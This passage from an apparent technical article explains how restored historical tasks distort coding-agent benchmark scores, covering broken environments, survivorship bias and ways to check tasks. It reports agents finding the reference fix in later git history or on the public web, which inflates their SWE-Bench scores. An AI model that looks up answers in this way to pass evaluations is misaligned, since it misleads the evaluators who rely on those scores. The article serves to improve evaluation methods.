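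Delays caused by other programs would not affect a grader that counts index reads, but an agent working on the slow loader might still mistake them for the fault. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by making an agent's command wait until enough processors and memory were free. The agent can't distinguish this wait from a slow response by the model, and its measurements are much closer to the true ones.

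### Later commits that contain the answer

An environment can also give the agent more than the engineer had. In the public containers for SWE-Bench Pro, the files match the base commit, but the repository's history still includes later commits, often with the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares these containers with copies that are identical except that the later history is gone:

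| Model | With later history | Without it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

The leak of later commits changed the order of the models. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by about three points with those commits available and lost by about three without them. Of 13 proprietary models, only the first three in the table dropped by more than about one point without the commits. The others rarely looked at them or gained little from doing so.

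Whether an agent reads the history matters as much as whether the history leaks. The open model Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.8% of the tasks when later history was available and the prompt told it to inspect the history before every edit, compared with 49.7% under ordinary instructions and with no later history. A seemingly harmless instruction such as "check who last changed this file" could therefore raise scores considerably in a repository where later history is still accessible.

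*Claw-SWE-Bench* describes the same fault in the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual. The program that built them removed later commits from Python repositories but not from those in other languages. Agents could find the fix by searching the commit history for a pull request number that appeared in the task description. After the researchers removed the later commits, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.0 points.

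Agents can also find the answer on the public web. Jain reports that after testers sealed the history and blocked most internet access, scores on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. An audit found that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all tasks. Because its score fell by only 14 points, Opus could probably solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

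These drops may slightly overstate the leakage. Cursor's stricter harness deletes the entire history, including older commits that the original engineer could read, so it may also make some tasks harder. The SWE-Bench Pro comparison in the table isolates leakage better because it removes only the history after the base commit.

Engineers also read the commit history as a normal part of their work. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a security bug in a Go package that cleans up web pages. The bug report suggested that an earlier change had caused the problem, so the agent searched the history for the issue number and found the fix with a single command. An engineer at the time might have run the same search, but the fix would not have been there yet. For some bugs, an older commit already contains a similar fix. Finding it isn't leakage, because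 the engineer could have found it too.

### A program that no longer has the bug

One altered program can change a task from diagnosing a bug to finding an existing fix. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in its container. But the container dated from after the fix, so that copy worked correctly. The agent concluded that the bug had already been solved and went looking for the fix, even though the code it was supposed to repair was still faulty.

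Live services can also change a task's difficulty. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks about requests, a Python library for web access, depend on outside test websites. When a site doesn't respond, a correct solution fails. An agent that runs these tests might spend its time changing code that was already correct.

Some conveniences also remove the original problem. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and it supplies datasets downloaded in advance "to reduce uninteresting technical hurdles". This is sensible when the task is to analyse the data. But the slow loader's problem was reading the data, and a copy on a fast local disk might hide it.

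### Two errors that can cancel out

Broken environments lower a score and leakage raises it. A simple model shows how they combine:

observed score = (1 − b) × (a + (1 − a) × l)

Here a is the agent's true ability, the share of tasks it would solve in sound environments. The share of environments in which every solution fails is b, and l is the share of otherwise failed tasks that the agent solves through leakage. If the true ability is 60%, 10% of the environments are broken and leakage rescues 5% of the failures, the observed score is

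0.9 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.558

or 55.8%, about four points too low. If leakage instead rescued one failure in six, the observed score would be exactly 60%. The tester would have the right number even though 10% of the tasks were impossible and the agent had found the answer to another 6%.

Fixing only one of the two problems would then make the score less accurate. Sealing the history alone would lower it to 54%, and repairing the environments alone would raise it to about 67%.

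The errors also cancel only at one level of ability. With the same broken environments and the same leakage, other agents would get the wrong score:

| True ability | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 75.0% |

The weaker agent's score is too high and the stronger one's is too low, so the gap between them appears to be 37.5 points instead of the true 50. The ranking stays the same in this model only because every agent benefits from leakage at the same rate. Real agents benefit at different rates, as the two versions of Opus show.

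The 10% is only an assumption, and published audits give little basis for a better number. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, but the four main types of fault it found were in the tests and task descriptions, so this isn't an estimate of broken environments. Environment faults that researchers have counted separately are rarer. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* mentions that three of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks always failed because of conditions specific to Amazon's cloud. Internal tasks that depend on many services could easily have a higher rate of environment faults.

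### When the hard tasks disappear

A score can also be wrong when every restored environment is perfect. Suppose a company has 100 old tasks. Sixty are self-contained, and the agent would solve 60% of them. Forty depend heavily on internal infrastructure, and the agent would solve 20% of those. Its score on all 100 would be

(60 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.20) / 100 = 44%

Now suppose the company can restore 54 of the self-contained tasks but only eight of the others. If the agent solves the same share of each type, its score becomes

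(54 × 0.60 + 8 × 0.20) / 62 ≈ 54.8%

The score has risen by almost 11 points because the harder type of task has mostly disappeared.

The company can correct for this by scoring the two types separately and weighting them 60 to 40, as in the original collection, but eight tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. An agent that solves 20% of such tasks would solve none of the eight about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). In that case, its corrected score would be 36%. If it solved three, the corrected score would be 51%. The correction also assumes that the eight are typical of the forty, but they may well have survived because they needed the least infrastructure.

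Losing a few tasks matters much less. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 tasks could have changed a score by at most 4.6 points, though that could still be enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

### Checking a restored task

The easiest useful check is to run the tests with the engineer's original fix, the reference change, in place. If they fail, the environment or the tests are broken. This would catch two SWE-bench Verified tasks that reject correct solutions because of faults in their setup. The check is worth repeating on different days, since a test that depends on an outside website may pass once and fail later.

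The check doesn't require finding the engineer's fix, so it can pass even when code search is broken, the logs are missing and the agent can't discover the cause.

An agent that does nothing submits the code unchanged and should fail every task. If it passes one, that task's tests don't depend on the work, like the wrongly labelled tests that Jha and colleagues found at Meta. This check requires almost no resources, but it can't detect leakage or a task that has become easier.

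A tester can check for leakage by telling an agent to search for the existing fix, for example in the repository history. If the agent finds it, ordinary agents might find it too. A failed search doesn't rule out leakage, because a more resourceful agent could still find the fix.

Removing one tool at a time, as in the experiments on code search and test running, helps estimate how much each tool contributes to an agent's performance. If a restored environment already lacks a tool, a tester can remove the same tool from recent tasks where everything works. The resulting drop in performance is a rough guide to the drop on older tasks.

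Chance makes small effects hard to see. Suppose an agent's result changes on 12% of tasks between two identical runs, roughly what the studies of repeated runs suggest. With n tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between a run with the tool and a run without it is about

1.96 × √(0.12 / n)

With 132 tasks the margin is 5.9 points, so the effect of a tool that contributes three points would probably go unnoticed. Running each version three times reduces the margin to about 3.4 points.

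Tools can also substitute for each other. If an environment has two kinds of code search, removing either may do no harm, while removing both could make many tasks much harder. Similarly, Meta's context files helped only when the other tools were weak. The combined effect of several tools therefore can't be predicted by adding up the results for each one.

The best way to check a task's difficulty is to have an engineer redo it. The engineer should be new to the problem and have the same description, tools and records as the agent. If the engineer needs to ask a colleague about the storage package, the task is missing that information. The engineer may also notice that the logs reveal the cause, or that a new function makes the fix trivial.

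Having engineers attempt the tasks to check that they can be solved takes a lot of staff time, so a company can usually check only a sample. If engineers solve all ten tasks in a random sample, up to 26% of the whole collection could still be unsolvable (at 95% confidence). If they solve all the tasks in a sample of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. Choosing the engineers is also difficult, because people on the team may remember the fix and outsiders may fail because they don't know the codebase.

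Comparing two restored versions of a task can't replace this check. The 89.7% agreement in the Microsoft experiment shows that agents did similarly on old and current code, but both versions may lack the same tools and colleagues.

### The original engineer's hours

A company may want to compare the agent's time with the engineer's, but this is usually harder than it looks from the records. For example, if the ticket for the slow loader was open for 30 hours and an agent fixes the restored version in 50 minutes, the agent seems to be 36 times as fast.

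The researcher slept, went to meetings and waited for GPUs during the 30 hours, so most of that time might not have been work on the problem. If only four hours were active work, the agent was 4.8 times as fast. If the researcher spent 90 minutes of those four hours installing an old version of the training program, which was already installed for the agent, the comparable time is two and a half hours and the agent was three times as fast.

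Other differences helped the researcher, who had dashboards that showed the GPUs waiting and a colleague who remembered the change in the storage package. Without that help, the same work might have taken eight hours, and the agent would look almost ten times as fast. None of these ratios accurately compares their speed, because the agent and the researcher did different jobs.

The hours the original work took are still useful for sorting tasks roughly by size, since a bug that took three days was probably harder than one that took 20 minutes. This sorting can fail when a simple fix took a week because the engineer was waiting for a cluster. To compare an agent directly with an engineer, the tester needs to time an engineer working in the restored environment and record waiting time separately for both.
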